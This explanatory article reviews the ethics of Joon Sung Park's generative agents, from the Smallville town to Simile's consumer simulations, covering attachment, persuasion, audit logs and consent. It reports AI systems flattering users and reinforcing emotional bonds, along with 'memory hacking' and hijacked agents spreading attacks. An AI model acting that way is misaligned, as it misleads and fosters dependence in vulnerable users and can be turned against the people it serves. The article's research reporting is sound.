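# Joon Sung Park on the Risks and Ethics of Generative Agents

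## What are generative agents, and which risks did their inventors name?

Generative agents are computer programs that imitate how a person, real or fictional, would behave. Each one relies on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue or answer text, and usually has a stored memory that keeps its behaviour consistent over time. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) introduced them with a small video-game town in which 25 agents played the inhabitants. The lead author was Joon Sung Park, then a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford University. His co-authors were Joseph C. O'Brien, Percy Liang and Michael S. Bernstein, also at Stanford, and Carrie J. Cai and Meredith Ringel Morris at Google. Near its end, the paper names four ethical risks and proposes a safeguard for each.

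The project's ambition went well beyond games. In *Simulation*, a 2026 interview on the Latent Space podcast, Park recalled an exercise that he, Liang and Bernstein called the time machine game. They imagined looking back from ten years in the future and asked which application of language models had mattered most. Their answer was recreating the world we live in. A personal assistant came a close second, and Park thought a good one would first need an accurate model of its user.

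### How the agents in Smallville work

The town is called Smallville. Park and his coauthors wrote one paragraph about each character's occupation and relationships. John Lin, for instance, runs a pharmacy and lives with his wife Mei and son Eddy. The software splits this paragraph into separate statements and stores them as the character's first memories. It then adds everything the character perceives or does to the same record, called the memory stream, as dated sentences in plain English.

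The model behind the characters, a version of ChatGPT, could not take in a whole memory stream at once, so the software has to select. It scores every memory:

*score = recency + importance + relevance*

Recency decays by a factor of 0.995 for each game hour since the software last retrieved the memory. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns when the memory enters the record (tidying a room got a 2, and asking a crush out on a date got an 8). Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the present situation. The software rescales all three scores to a range of 0 to 1, adds them with equal weight, and gives the model as many of the top-scoring memories as will fit.

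Two further processes, reflection and planning, build on this record. Reflection starts whenever the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times per game day. The model receives the latest 100 memories and proposes three questions that could be answered from them. The software then retrieves memories relevant to each question, and the model draws general conclusions from them, which are added to the memory stream. In one example, the researchers asked Klaus, a student character, to pick one acquaintance to spend an hour with. Without reflection he named the dormitory neighbour he passed most often, but with it he named Maria, who shares his interest in research. For planning, the model drafts a day in five to eight blocks, breaks these into hours and then into steps of 5 to 15 minutes, and revises the plan when something happens. Without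 a plan, Klaus ate lunch three times, at noon, 12:30 and one.

Verbs such as "ate" and "named" are shorthand here and don't imply genuine agency. Park and his co-authors make the same point in a footnote, where they compare their agents to animated Disney characters.

The best-known result involves a Valentine's Day party. Park and his co-authors gave one character, Isabella Rodriguez, the intention to hold the party at the town café, and gave another, Maria, a crush on a character named Klaus. They scripted nothing else. At the start only Isabella knew about the party. After two game days 13 of the 25 characters knew, and the researchers checked each one's memory stream for the conversation where they had heard about it. Five of the 12 invited characters came at the right time, including Maria and Klaus. When the researchers questioned the seven who didn't come, three cited other commitments,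 and four said they were interested but had made no plan to go.

The characters were also too agreeable. Isabella rarely turned down a suggestion for her party, even a Shakespeare reading that had nothing to do with her character, and she later professed an interest in English literature. Park and his colleagues suspect this is a side effect of training chat models to follow instructions. It matters ethically because an agent that drifts toward the wishes of whoever talks to it is probably easier to grow fond of and less reliable as a stand-in for a person.

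### What the believability test measured

Park and his colleagues tested how believable the agents were, meaning how human their behaviour seemed to an observer. They interviewed the agents about themselves, their memories, their plans, their reactions to surprises ("Your breakfast is burning!") and their opinions of others. One hundred evaluators each watched a replay of one agent's life and then ranked five sets of answers. One set came from the full system, and three came from versions without some or all of the memory, reflection and planning. Crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, wrote the fifth after watching the same replay.

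The full system scored highest, with 29.9 on a rating scale similar to the one for chess players. The version without reflection scored 26.9, and the version without reflection or planning scored 25.6. The crowdworkers scored 23.0 and the version with no access to its memory stream scored 21.2, a difference too small to be statistically significant.

The test showed that the agents were convincing, but it could not show that they were accurate, because there is no real John Lin whose answers the program could get right or wrong. Park and his coauthors also meant the crowdworkers as a check on basic competence, and say that they do not represent the best a human could do.

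Agents can still raise ethical questions just by being convincing. People might confide in a believable agent, let it run their home, mistake it for a friend online or use it in place of real customers in a survey. They have no reason to do any of this with a game character that has three stock lines. In *On the Ethical Considerations of Generative Agents*, Diamond and Banerjee (2024) attribute the difference to the agents' architecture, in which persona, memory and reflection make them seem more human than assistants like Siri, although they are not fundamentally more intelligent.

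### The four risks and their safeguards

Park and his co-authors set out the following list.

| Risk | What could go wrong | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Attachment | Users form parasocial relationships, one-sided bonds with something that cannot return the feeling, and come to depend on it | Agents disclose that they are computer programs; developers make them "value-aligned", so that they avoid behaviour inappropriate to the context, such as returning a confession of love |
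| Errors | An application acts on a wrong guess about what its user wants, with results from annoyance to outright harm | Developers follow established practice in human-AI design and work out how errors might reach the user |
| Deepfakes, misinformation and tailored persuasion | Malicious users turn agents to deception | Platforms that host agents keep an audit log of inputs and outputs |
| Over-reliance | Designers consult agents in place of the people whom a design affects | Developers never substitute agents for real human input, and use them for early prototypes or for tests too difficult or risky to run with people |

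The safeguards differ in strength. The fourth is worded as a flat prohibition. The third, logging, is a deterrent, and the authors concede that it cannot directly prevent misuse. On errors, they mostly point to existing guidelines and add that harm is unlikely in a video game. That applies to Smallville but not to the household application they describe elsewhere in the paper, in which an agent learns a woman's routine, brews her coffee, helps get the children ready for school and adjusts the lights to her mood. All four safeguards rely on developers and platforms to restrain themselves, and the paper's experiments tested the agents' believability, not the safeguards.

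Park defended raising ethical concerns early in *Computational Agents Exhibit Believable Humanlike Behavior* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). "It's always better to over-worry about ethical problems at the beginning," he said, than to regret it later. He expected agents to worsen disinformation mainly by spreading it faster, since it would seem to come from a trusted, humanlike source. The article also mentions a safeguard that the paper does not list, "auditor agents" that would step in when another agent behaves inappropriately.

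### From fictional characters to real people

Park's next large project simulated real people instead of invented townspeople. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, built simulations of them, and compared the simulated answers with the participants' own. The study was given its present title in a November 2026 revision, which also discloses that Park, Liang and Bernstein, half of the 2023 team, are co-founders of Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour. The researchers designed the study, collected the data and ran the first analyses before the company was founded, and made the revisions afterwards.

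Park is chief executive of Simile. Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm which represented the company, announced in February 2026 that Index Ventures had led a $100 million funding round. Dina (2026), in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers*, reports that Greenoaks led a second round of $200 million in July, which valued Simile at $2 billion. Park told Latent Space that when a customer names a population, such as Californians in their twenties and thirties, Simile recruits and pays people from that group, with their consent, and models them. The customer can then give the models surveys, experiments or focus-group questions. CVS Health, the pharmacy chain, used 400,000 of these "agentic twins" to study how to get patients to take their medicine, and Dina also lists Deloitte and the finance app Wealthfront as clients. Simile's statement of purpose, *The Simulation Company*,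 includes other uses, such as rehearsing earnings calls, modeling litigation outcomes and testing policy changes. The company's long-term goal is to simulate all eight billion people on Earth.

### What critics say the list omits

Two works from 2024 supply most of the missing items. N'yoma Diamond and Soumya Banerjee, of the University of Cambridge, wrote about the Smallville architecture. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, wrote more broadly in *Frontier AI Ethics* (2024) about assistants and companions that use software tools and act without supervision, so his worries apply only partly to simulated people. Diamond and Banerjee summarise his worries as unhealthy dependence, displaced labour, the commodification of attention, and weaker privacy and security.

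Privacy is the most obvious gap in the paper's list of risks. Smallville's residents are simulated, but the household agent described in the same paper would record when a real person wakes, what she needs and how she feels after work. Park's later research did address privacy. He and his colleagues do not publicly release their interviews with participants or the simulations built from them, and the participants consented only to academic use of their data.

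Diamond and Banerjee expect organisations to use agents to automate work that people now do, and they urge developers to build tools that supplement workers. The 2023 warning about over-reliance is related, but it concerns users' voice in the design process rather than jobs. Park's later work has made the question more pressing. An AI interviewer conducted all 1,052 interviews in the Stanford study, and Park and colleagues note that this kind of data collection used to take large teams of human interviewers. They add that automated interviews do not replace qualitative research, but that point concerns method rather than the interviewers' livelihoods. Simile sells a faster and cheaper alternative to conventional market research. None of this proves that anyone has lost work to simulated respondents, but the incentive to automate that Diamond and Banerjee describe is now part of Simile's business.

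They also warn that researchers may misread their own experiments. They argue that a result from generative agents describes only the software and its language model, because nothing causally links the agents' behaviour to that of humans. Asking real people as well would not fix this if the researcher still treated the simulation as a small society. Park's later work has addressed this omission more fully than the others. In the study of 1,052 people, Park and his colleagues compare simulations with the people they are based on, measure several known distortions, and caution that their findings do not establish that simulated observations can or should replace human ones.

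Park and his co-authors discuss some of the apparent omissions elsewhere in the 2023 paper, as technical limitations. They write that agents will inherit the biases of their language models and may portray marginalised groups poorly, and the later study compares accuracy across political, racial and gender groups. They also mention "memory hacking", in which a carefully crafted conversation convinces an agent of an event that never happened. Diamond and Banerjee add that a hijacked agent might hold sensitive information and pass the attack on to other agents like a computer worm. They recommend isolating agents or requiring human authorisation for sensitive actions, and would prefer that developers not use agents at all where a hijacking could do serious damage.

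Their remaining concerns are energy use, and exploitation and forced labour in the supply chains for chips and batteries. These apply to nearly any heavy use of language models, and the two authors acknowledge that not all their concerns are exclusive to generative agents. But simulation tends to multiply the cost. Simulating 25 characters for two game days cost thousands of dollars in 2023, and the plan is now to simulate billions. The study of 1,052 people lists neither hijacking nor resource use among its limitations.

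Lazar raises a further difficulty that affects the first safeguard in the table. He argues that steering what a model will and will not do in effect governs the people who use it, and that this power is on its face illegitimate if nobody can inspect how the model settles conflicts between its principles. The 2023 paper asks developers to make agents value-aligned without saying who should choose the values. Park has since shown some concern about a related kind of power. He told Latent Space that Simile had not yet worked deeply in politics, despite a partnership with the polling firm Gallup, and wanted guardrails in place before it served that market.

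## Does telling people that an agent is a machine keep them from getting attached?

Telling people that an agent is a machine probably isn't enough to prevent attachment, because people attribute human feelings to agents, as the 2023 paper observes. This can make a product more engaging, but it can also lead users to rely on an agent too much or become emotionally attached to it. Park and colleagues propose that agents should disclose that they are machines, and that their behaviour should be value-aligned, which would stop them from returning a user's confession of love.

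Users may form these bonds, in the paper's words, "despite being aware that generative agents are computational entities". If awareness doesn't prevent the bond, a statement that only makes users aware won't either. Meredith Ringel Morris, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, returned to the subject with another team in *The Code That Binds Us* (Manzini, Keeling et al., 2024). They describe the tendency to see machines as human as largely involuntary, and warn that users could become dependent on an assistant without its developers intending it.

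People can know that an agent is a machine and still get attached to it, without being deluded. Maeda and Quan-Haase point out in *When Human-AI Interactions Become Parasocial* (2024) that people may treat a program "as if" it were a person out of politeness, playfulness or immersion. They cite LovePlus, a video game whose players build a pseudo-relationship with a character and reported feeling affirmed by it. They also cite lonelygirl15, a mid-2000s YouTube series about a person's everyday life. Many viewers felt resentful when they learned that an actress was playing the main character, and some attacked her.

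The lonelygirl15 case suggests that the best defence of disclosure is that it prevents deception even when it doesn't prevent attachment. Someone who knows they are confiding in a program can take that into account when it gives advice, and won't feel betrayed later. The second principle then has to ensure that the agent doesn't encourage the attachment. Dividing the work this way is sensible, but it relies mostly on the vaguer principle.

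Disclosure is also more awkward for a generative agent than for an ordinary chatbot. John Lin is meant to seem like a pharmacist with a wife and son, and frequent reminders that he is a machine would spoil that illusion. A single notice at the start might have little effect on a user who then talks to him for weeks. The 2023 paper does not specify how often an agent should disclose that it is a machine.

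### What happened to people who knew

The main trials involve chatbots rather than characters with simulated lives, so they test the argument only indirectly. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The team came from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

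Most participants, who knew they were using ChatGPT, did not become very attached. Emotional dependence, which covers distress at separation and a feeling of needing the chatbot, averaged 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week. Participants who spent more time with it ended the month lonelier and more dependent, and socialised less with other people, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to heavier use rather than the other way round. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, though because every group used a chatbot, Fang and colleagues cannot rule out other causes for the drop, such as holidays or the season.

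At the same level of daily use, people who heard either voice were less dependent than those who typed, and those who heard the engaging voice were the least dependent. This counts against the assumption that people always get most attached to the most humanlike design. But the differences were small, and people with the engaging voice also talked for longer (6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 for text), so adjusting for time may hide one way an appealing voice creates dependence. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper, reports that participants received $100 for completing the study, so they may differ considerably from people who seek out an AI companion on their own.

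A second four-week trial gives stronger evidence because the researchers varied the most relevant behaviour, how strongly the model sought a relationship. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made five versions of the language model Llama-3.1-70B by adjusting its internal activations. The versions ranged from a formal, distant one to one that joked, simulated emotions and claimed to have had experiences of its own. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to these versions for conversations of five to ten minutes every weekday. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation, as a baseline.

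On scales from 0 to 100, people who talked to the relationship-seeking versions scored about 6 points higher on sadness when conversations ended than people who talked to the relationship-avoiding ones. They also scored 10 points higher on feeling understood and 6 points higher on wanting AI companionship in the future. Their emotional and social health was no better or worse. Users rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth.

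Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants came to want the model more while liking it less, a pattern they regard as a sign of dependence. They estimate that one additional person would show it for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one. The estimate rises to one in every 11 when people who used a relationship-seeking model and talked about emotional topics are compared with people who did neither. These are behavioural signals in a general population, not diagnoses.

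Most participants still believed that AI is not truly conscious, and on average they saw their model as more of a tool than a friend. But the relationship-seeking versions moved them 14 points towards "friend" and raised their belief that AI is truly conscious by 5 points. This is also a problem for disclosure, because the way an agent behaves can gradually undermine its statement that it is a program.

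Other studies are less worrying. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports a week-long experiment in which participants who talked to a chatbot were less lonely afterwards than a control group on four of the seven days. The experiment measured loneliness straight after each session, and the relief may not last. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The researchers found no overall difference in loneliness or human relationships, and a follow-up four weeks later found that the word games had been more habit-forming.

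*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) notes that several studies link the use of AI companions with more loneliness on average, while others found that chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did. The correlation doesn't show what causes the loneliness, since users may have turned to AI because they were lonely, become lonelier by using it, or both.

### Reminders and disclosure laws

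*Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) describes teenagers who were acutely aware that they were talking to a machine, yet some still felt guilt, grief or obligation towards it. If people can become attached despite knowing this, it is not obvious what repeated reminders would add.

The researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo go further and argue that reminders could do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their February 2026 opinion paper. They note that people often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them or gossip, and that confiding tends to deepen attachment. A reminder could also make an isolated person feel more alone, and they fear it could contribute to suicidal thoughts in extreme cases. They think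 reminders may be less risky in conversations that are not emotionally intense.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's paper makes an argument but reports no experiment. It gives good reasons to doubt that people get attached because they don't know the agent is a machine, but the claim that reminders strengthen attachment needs a direct test. Neither four-week trial tested it, because neither compared people who received reminders with people who didn't. The two researchers call for studies of when chatbots should send reminders and when they should pause them.

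California lawmakers have required disclosure without waiting for an answer to this question. SB 243, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), which became law on 13 October 2025, requires operators to tell users that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking it human. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that the law does not explain how to apply this test, and suggests that cautious companies disclose anyway. Operators must always tell users they know to be minors that the chatbot is artificial. At least every three hours during a continuing conversation, they must also remind these users to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.

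For adults, SB 243 seems to target deception, which disclosure can plausibly prevent. For minors, it also seems intended to interrupt long sessions, and the doubts about reminders apply to that goal. The law also requires operators to have procedures to prevent content about suicidal ideation or self-harm and to direct users to crisis helplines, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* explains. It took effect on 1 January 2026, and annual reporting begins on 1 July 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Companion Chatbots (SB 243) enters into force with grace period*. New York also requires chatbots to give regular reminders.

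### Training an agent not to return affection

The second principle needs more detail before a developer can follow it, and Manzini and colleagues supply some. They recommend that developers test for emotional dependence and avoid designs meant to create it, such as an assistant that tells users it missed them. They also suggest borrowing from the professional norms of therapists, who combine friendliness with emotional distance.

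Singh and colleagues tested something close to the 2023 paper's example of a love confession. They had one language model play four fictional users, including Ray, a recently widowed retiree. Each user began with an ordinary request or small talk. Over up to 12 exchanges, the user then treated the chatbot as increasingly human, grew more affectionate, relied on it more, or did all three. The researchers ran 800 conversations, including controls without escalation, with eight models that were free to consumers in April 2026. Two other AI systems scored every reply from 0, for keeping a boundary, to 3, for actively reinforcing the bond.

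When the user became more affectionate, all eight models encouraged the bond more than in the control conversations, according to the main judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The increase ranged from 0.13 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.06 for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In one conversation Gemini came close to taking back a disclosure when it told the simulated widower, "You aren't just a session of data to me; you are Ray."

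The sizes of these effects are uncertain. The second judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, rarely gave a zero, and the two judges disagreed on 10 of 24 main comparisons. A Claude model also both played the users and gave Claude models the best marks, which raises a concern about favouritism. But GPT-5.2 ranked the eight models in almost the same order, so favouritism probably doesn't explain the ranking. Models from the same company behaved alike whatever their size, and Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that companies' training choices make the difference. If so, developers can meet the second principle at least in part. The experiment involved no real users, so it measures only how models behave, not whether anyone becomes attached.

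Smallville's characters yielded to one another in a similar way, with no affectionate user involved. Isabella agreed to other characters' ideas for her party, and over time their interests shaped her own. She told an interviewer that she had been exploring ways to promote "creativity and innovation in my community". Park and colleagues suspect that instruction training caused this, and it may also explain why Mei greeted her own husband so formally.

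Isabella's behaviour suggests why the second principle is hard to meet, although the Smallville experiment did not test this. Developers commonly train chat models on people's ratings of individual replies. Someone who has just confessed love will probably prefer a warm answer to a tactful refusal, so training on these ratings pushes the model towards the behaviour the principle forbids. Users are not well placed to correct for this. *Technological folie à deux*, an article on chatbots and mental health, notes that users typically underestimate how much chatbots tell them what they want to hear.

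A generative agent's memory could add to the problem, though the available evidence gives this worry little support. The Smallville software rated asking a crush out on a date as highly important, so a confession of love would probably keep resurfacing in later conversations, along with the agent's reply. But when Kirk and colleagues gave some participants a model with access to their earlier conversations, the access made little difference in most respects.

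They do offer some support for the point about ratings. They scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones sought relationships more, by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. They suggest that training on short-term preferences may be one reason. Making agents as cold as possible isn't a good solution either. Among participants who chose to say goodbye to the coldest version at the end of the study, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions. But users found the relationship-avoiding models just as helpful as the warm ones and slightly more engaging with each session, so making an agent more reserved may hurt a company less than first impressions suggest.

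## Can audit logs and consent rules prevent deception and the misuse of people's likenesses?

Disclosure only works if whoever runs an agent wants to be honest. A propagandist who uses an agent to pose as a journalist will not have it announce that it is software. To counter such deception, Park and his co-authors proposed in 2023 that platforms hosting generative agents keep an audit log of what users ask of the agents and what the agents produce.

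Park and his coauthors were concerned about three existing dangers: deepfakes (synthetic images, audio or video that imitate real people), misinformation, and persuasion tailored to its target. They don't explain how agents would make these worse, but the design of the Smallville agents suggests one way. An ordinary chatbot can write a false post, but an agent with a memory stream could also keep up a false identity for weeks, because its software stores what it has told each contact and what they have told it.

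### What an audit log can catch

A log would let the host detect misuse, verify what happened and intervene, for example by closing an account. It might also deter misuse by making discovery more likely. Park and his co-authors concede that logging cannot stop misuse directly. But their system took them about a year to build, and they thought the effort required might discourage people from setting up their own agents, which no host would log.

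*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (The Record, 2026) reports that OpenAI banned accounts behind two campaigns. The Russian operators had used ChatGPT to forge supposedly leaked documents. The Iranian operators had invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets ran nearly 100 articles under their names. OpenAI could act because it runs the service and can examine how accounts use it. But the risk of exposure had not deterred either group, and by the time OpenAI acted, the articles were out and some of the Russian claims had spread far enough to draw official denials.

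A log is also useless if nobody reads it, but reading it can intrude on users' privacy. On a companion platform, a complete log would contain everything that lonely users had confided to their agents. The 2023 paper does not discuss who should have access to the log or how long a host should keep it.

None of this helps when people run a model on their own computers. Anyone can download Llama, the model that researchers adjusted to seek or avoid relationships in the four-week British trial. A propagandist could use it to run agents without a host that could log their activity or close an account.

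The year of work no longer offers much protection either. Park's team published the Smallville code, and later the code for building agents from interviews. Newer language models have also made it less necessary to select memories as the Smallville software did. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), the first version of the study of 1,052 adults, Park, Zou and colleagues gave the model each person's entire interview transcript, about 6,500 words on average. They added notes the model had written in the role of a psychologist, behavioural economist, political scientist or demographer, and asked it to predict the person's answer.

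Because the method is public, the main obstacle to copying a particular person is getting enough material about them. The team restricted access to the interviews and the agents built on them, which matters more than keeping the code secret would have. But copying someone may not require a two-hour interview. When the researchers randomly removed 80% of each transcript in a test on 100 participants, the agents' normalised accuracy on a large social survey fell only from 0.85 to 0.79. Many public figures have said far more than that in podcasts and interviews. Predicting survey answers is not the same as impersonating someone convincingly, but an impostor can fool an audience without getting the person's opinions right.

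### How much does tailored persuasion add?

Concern about tailored persuasion depends on whether personal data makes a message more convincing. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 900 people to short online debates against another person or GPT-4. Some human and AI opponents received basic details about the participant, such as age, gender, education and political affiliation.

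GPT-4 with these details was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64.4% of the comparisons that were not ties. It raised by 81% the odds that a participant would agree more with the opposing side, with a wide uncertainty range of 26% to 161%. Without the details, GPT-4 had no statistically significant advantage over humans. Participants who faced GPT-4 recognised it as an AI about three-quarters of the time, so it did not need to pass as human to be persuasive.

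Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found much less benefit from personal data in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In three experiments, nearly 77,000 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. Personalisation moved opinions by less than one additional point on a 100-point scale. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more so. These methods worked largely by getting the model to pack its replies with information, and where they increased its persuasiveness, they also made its claims less accurate.

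The two results conflict less than they appear to, because they come from different comparisons. Salvi and colleagues' main figure compares a personalised AI with humans who had no personal data, so it combines the effect of tailoring with any advantage GPT-4 already had. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with AI in a far larger sample, so theirs is probably the better estimate of what tailoring adds in politics. Neither team gave its models a two-hour interview about the target's life, so richer data might still have a larger effect. If Hackenburg and colleagues are right, protecting personal data will do little to stop mass persuasion, because models can persuade people effectively without it.

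Labelling doesn't seem to weaken the messages either. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages shifted opinions by an average of 9.74 percentage points, and the labels made no significant difference. The labels also didn't change how accurate people judged the messages to be or whether they intended to share them.

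Of the people who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but knowing the author didn't change their response to the argument. Similarly, people can become attached to a companion they know is a machine. The experiment tested single messages on a few policies, and calling the AI an "expert" may have given it some authority. A label could still matter when the deception is about identity, as with the seven invented journalists, whose articles depended on readers believing they were real reporters.

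A propagandist could also use generative agents without letting them contact anyone. Park told Latent Space that customers often use Simile's simulations for concept testing, comparing messages or products. He added that most decision-makers want to know how to shape the future, not just predict it. A propagandist could use the same kind of test to find which of a hundred misleading messages works best on a particular group. A human would then send that message, so a rule requiring agents to identify themselves would not apply.

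An audit log would record the test, but a health department and a disinformation campaign might both ask which message about a vaccine people find most convincing. To tell them apart, the host would have to know who the customer was and how they planned to use the answer. Simile warns in a version of its funding announcement, *Announcing our $100M Series A*, that simulators can help society "or be used to manipulate it".

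### Who controls a simulation of a real person?

The 2023 paper focused mainly on the people an agent might deceive, but an agent that imitates a real person can harm that person too. In *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, a Stanford policy brief published in May 2025, Park, Zou and colleagues describe several such harms. Leaked interviews could expose sensitive details, and someone could use a person's likeness without permission. Someone could also manipulate an agent into making a defamatory statement and attribute it to the participant. The brief also raises concerns about fraud and the simulation of dead people, and suggests that policymakers consider firm rules on when anyone may simulate a person at all.

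In Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals’ Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*, Park compares an agent to a self-portrait and argues that, like genomic data, it should belong to and be controlled by the person it represents.

The comparison with genomic data also shows why individual ownership is not quite enough. Like a genome, a life story reveals things about relatives who never agreed to take part. To illustrate how they summarised interviews, the researchers describe someone who has married twice and has two children who live elsewhere. The interviewee can consent to sharing this, but the former spouse and the children have no say.

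### What the participants agreed to

The Stanford team worked with the university's ethics board for more than six months on the consent procedure. Participants agreed that the researchers could use their data to build models that simulate them, and that other researchers might gain access for academic purposes only. The team replaced participants' names with pseudonyms but warned that this could not guarantee anonymity. It also warned that future models might infer more from the same interviews than current ones can, and promised to tell participants about changes that significantly affected their privacy.

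Participants can withdraw at any time, and the team promises to honour requests to delete data for 25 years after the study, to the best of its ability. This is unusually generous for a study that paid each participant at most $110. But the published procedure does not cover what happens to an agent when its participant dies, although the oldest participant was 84. A participant's views may also change long before the 25 years are up, while the agent keeps answering from an interview recorded in 2024. The agent could then misrepresent the participant even if nobody had tampered with it.

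The rules for access are in a supplement to the 2024 version, under the heading "Research Access for the Agent Bank". Park and colleagues consider what users may ask, whether they see individual or combined answers, and who may use the system. Complete freedom on all three would be the most useful for research, but a user could identify a participant through probing questions without seeing the transcript. They settle on two levels of access, both through an interface that returns answers while the interviews stay with Stanford.

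| | Open access | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Fixed tasks, such as the surveys in the study | The researcher's own questions |
| Answers | Combined results for a group | Individual agents' answers |
| Conditions | Academic researchers sign a usage agreement | Researchers also explain their purpose and the possible harms to participants, and the team must approve the project |

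The researchers limit use to non-commercial work. They considered requiring every user to get approval from their institution's ethics board, but noted that this would slow adoption in fields such as machine learning, where such approval is uncommon. The plan relies on the Stanford team's review instead.

Combined answers are not automatically anonymous. Researchers with open access can ask about subgroups, some of which are tiny. Only about five participants (0.48%) identified as Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander. The plan gives no minimum group size, so a series of overlapping queries might isolate one agent's answers. Those answers would be a simulation's guesses, not the person's own words, but guesses about someone's religion or politics can still do harm.

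### From catching abusers to informing participants

The 2024 supplement again describes an audit log, with much the same purpose as in 2023. The Stanford team would use it to monitor how researchers used the interface, and loosen or tighten access depending on what they found. The log would protect participants, but the supplement does not mention showing it to them.

The Stanford HAI article and the policy brief give participants a much larger role. Participants could see what their agents were doing and control them over time. In the brief, Park and colleagues suggest that someone might grant permission one day and withdraw it a month later. The log, which in 2023 was a tool for the host, here also serves the person portrayed, who might object to a use that the host considers acceptable. The log could also help with false quotations, because participants could check whether their agent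 had produced a statement and what question had prompted it.

The published documents don't make clear whether the team ever built a log that participants could view. Stanford HAI reports that the team "established an audit log for the use of every agent", while in the brief the team says only that it "proposed the possibility" of one. Both accounts might be true if Stanford logged researchers' queries but had not yet opened the log to participants. Participant access is therefore best treated as a proposal.

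Even a working log records a question only after someone has asked it, so a participant can object but can't refuse beforehand. Withdrawing also doesn't delete answers that researchers have already downloaded. Park told Stanford HAI that people should be able to remove an agent "from all contexts where it is functioning". Stanford can come close to this because it holds the transcripts and runs the interface. If a transcript leaked, anyone could rebuild the agent with the published code. The log wouldn't record questions put to that copy, and the participant's withdrawal wouldn't remove it.

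### Consent in a commercial company

The problem is harder for Simile. Park told Latent Space that the company collects data from tens of thousands of people every week and can reach tens of millions worldwide through partnerships with survey panels. He said Simile cares "a lot about the consent process" and that people know they are joining a community in which the company will represent them in different forms.

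Park confirmed that Simile can reuse a person's data in every later study. This makes the business efficient, but it also makes the original consent very broad. Someone might happily help a pharmacy improve its reminders but object to helping a company market gambling. Asking again before every study would respect that difference but would remove much of the speed that customers pay for. A log that participants could read, with the option to exclude certain uses, would be a reasonable compromise.

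Deletion is also harder for Simile, which trains its own models on human data. In the 2024 Stanford design, a person's data is in a transcript that the software gives to an unchanged language model, so deleting the transcript disables the agent. Deleting someone's file from Simile's records would not remove what a model had already learned from it, and the company would probably have to retrain the model or accept that some influence remains.

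Consent from recruited participants may not cover all of the data either. Park said that some customers give Simile a glimpse of how their own users behave, and he described transaction records and data scraped from the web as useful behavioural data. The people in this data may have agreed only to a shop's or website's general terms.

It is also unclear where Simile's first interviews came from. The Next Web (2026) reports that Simile interviewed 1,000 representative people for two hours each, then worked with Gallup to add input from a few million more. This closely matches the Stanford study, whose participants agreed only to academic use. The article may have conflated the two, or Simile may have run similar interviews of its own. There is no public evidence that Simile used the Stanford interviews, but the company could settle the question by saying where its interviews came from.

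Simile's public commitments are much less detailed than Stanford's. The version of its funding announcement that warns about manipulation also promises simulations "grounded in consent", privacy-preserving methods and safeguards against misuse. As of February 2026, Simile's home page did not mention consent, withdrawal or auditing. Web searches turned up no privacy policy, withdrawal procedure or description of an audit log. The company may well have these and show them to participants when they sign up, but outsiders can't currently check whether its promises match the protections Park described at Stanford.

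Gallup has been more specific about deception. In *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, Marlar and Ritter explain that Gallup and Simile create agents from in-depth interviews that about 1,000 members of Gallup's survey panel have given since autumn 2025. They acknowledge that the technology could erode public trust and promise never to present simulated answers as human ones, which protects people who read Gallup's results. But the article does not explain what the panel members agreed to or how they could withdraw their agents.

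## When can simulated people stand in for real ones?

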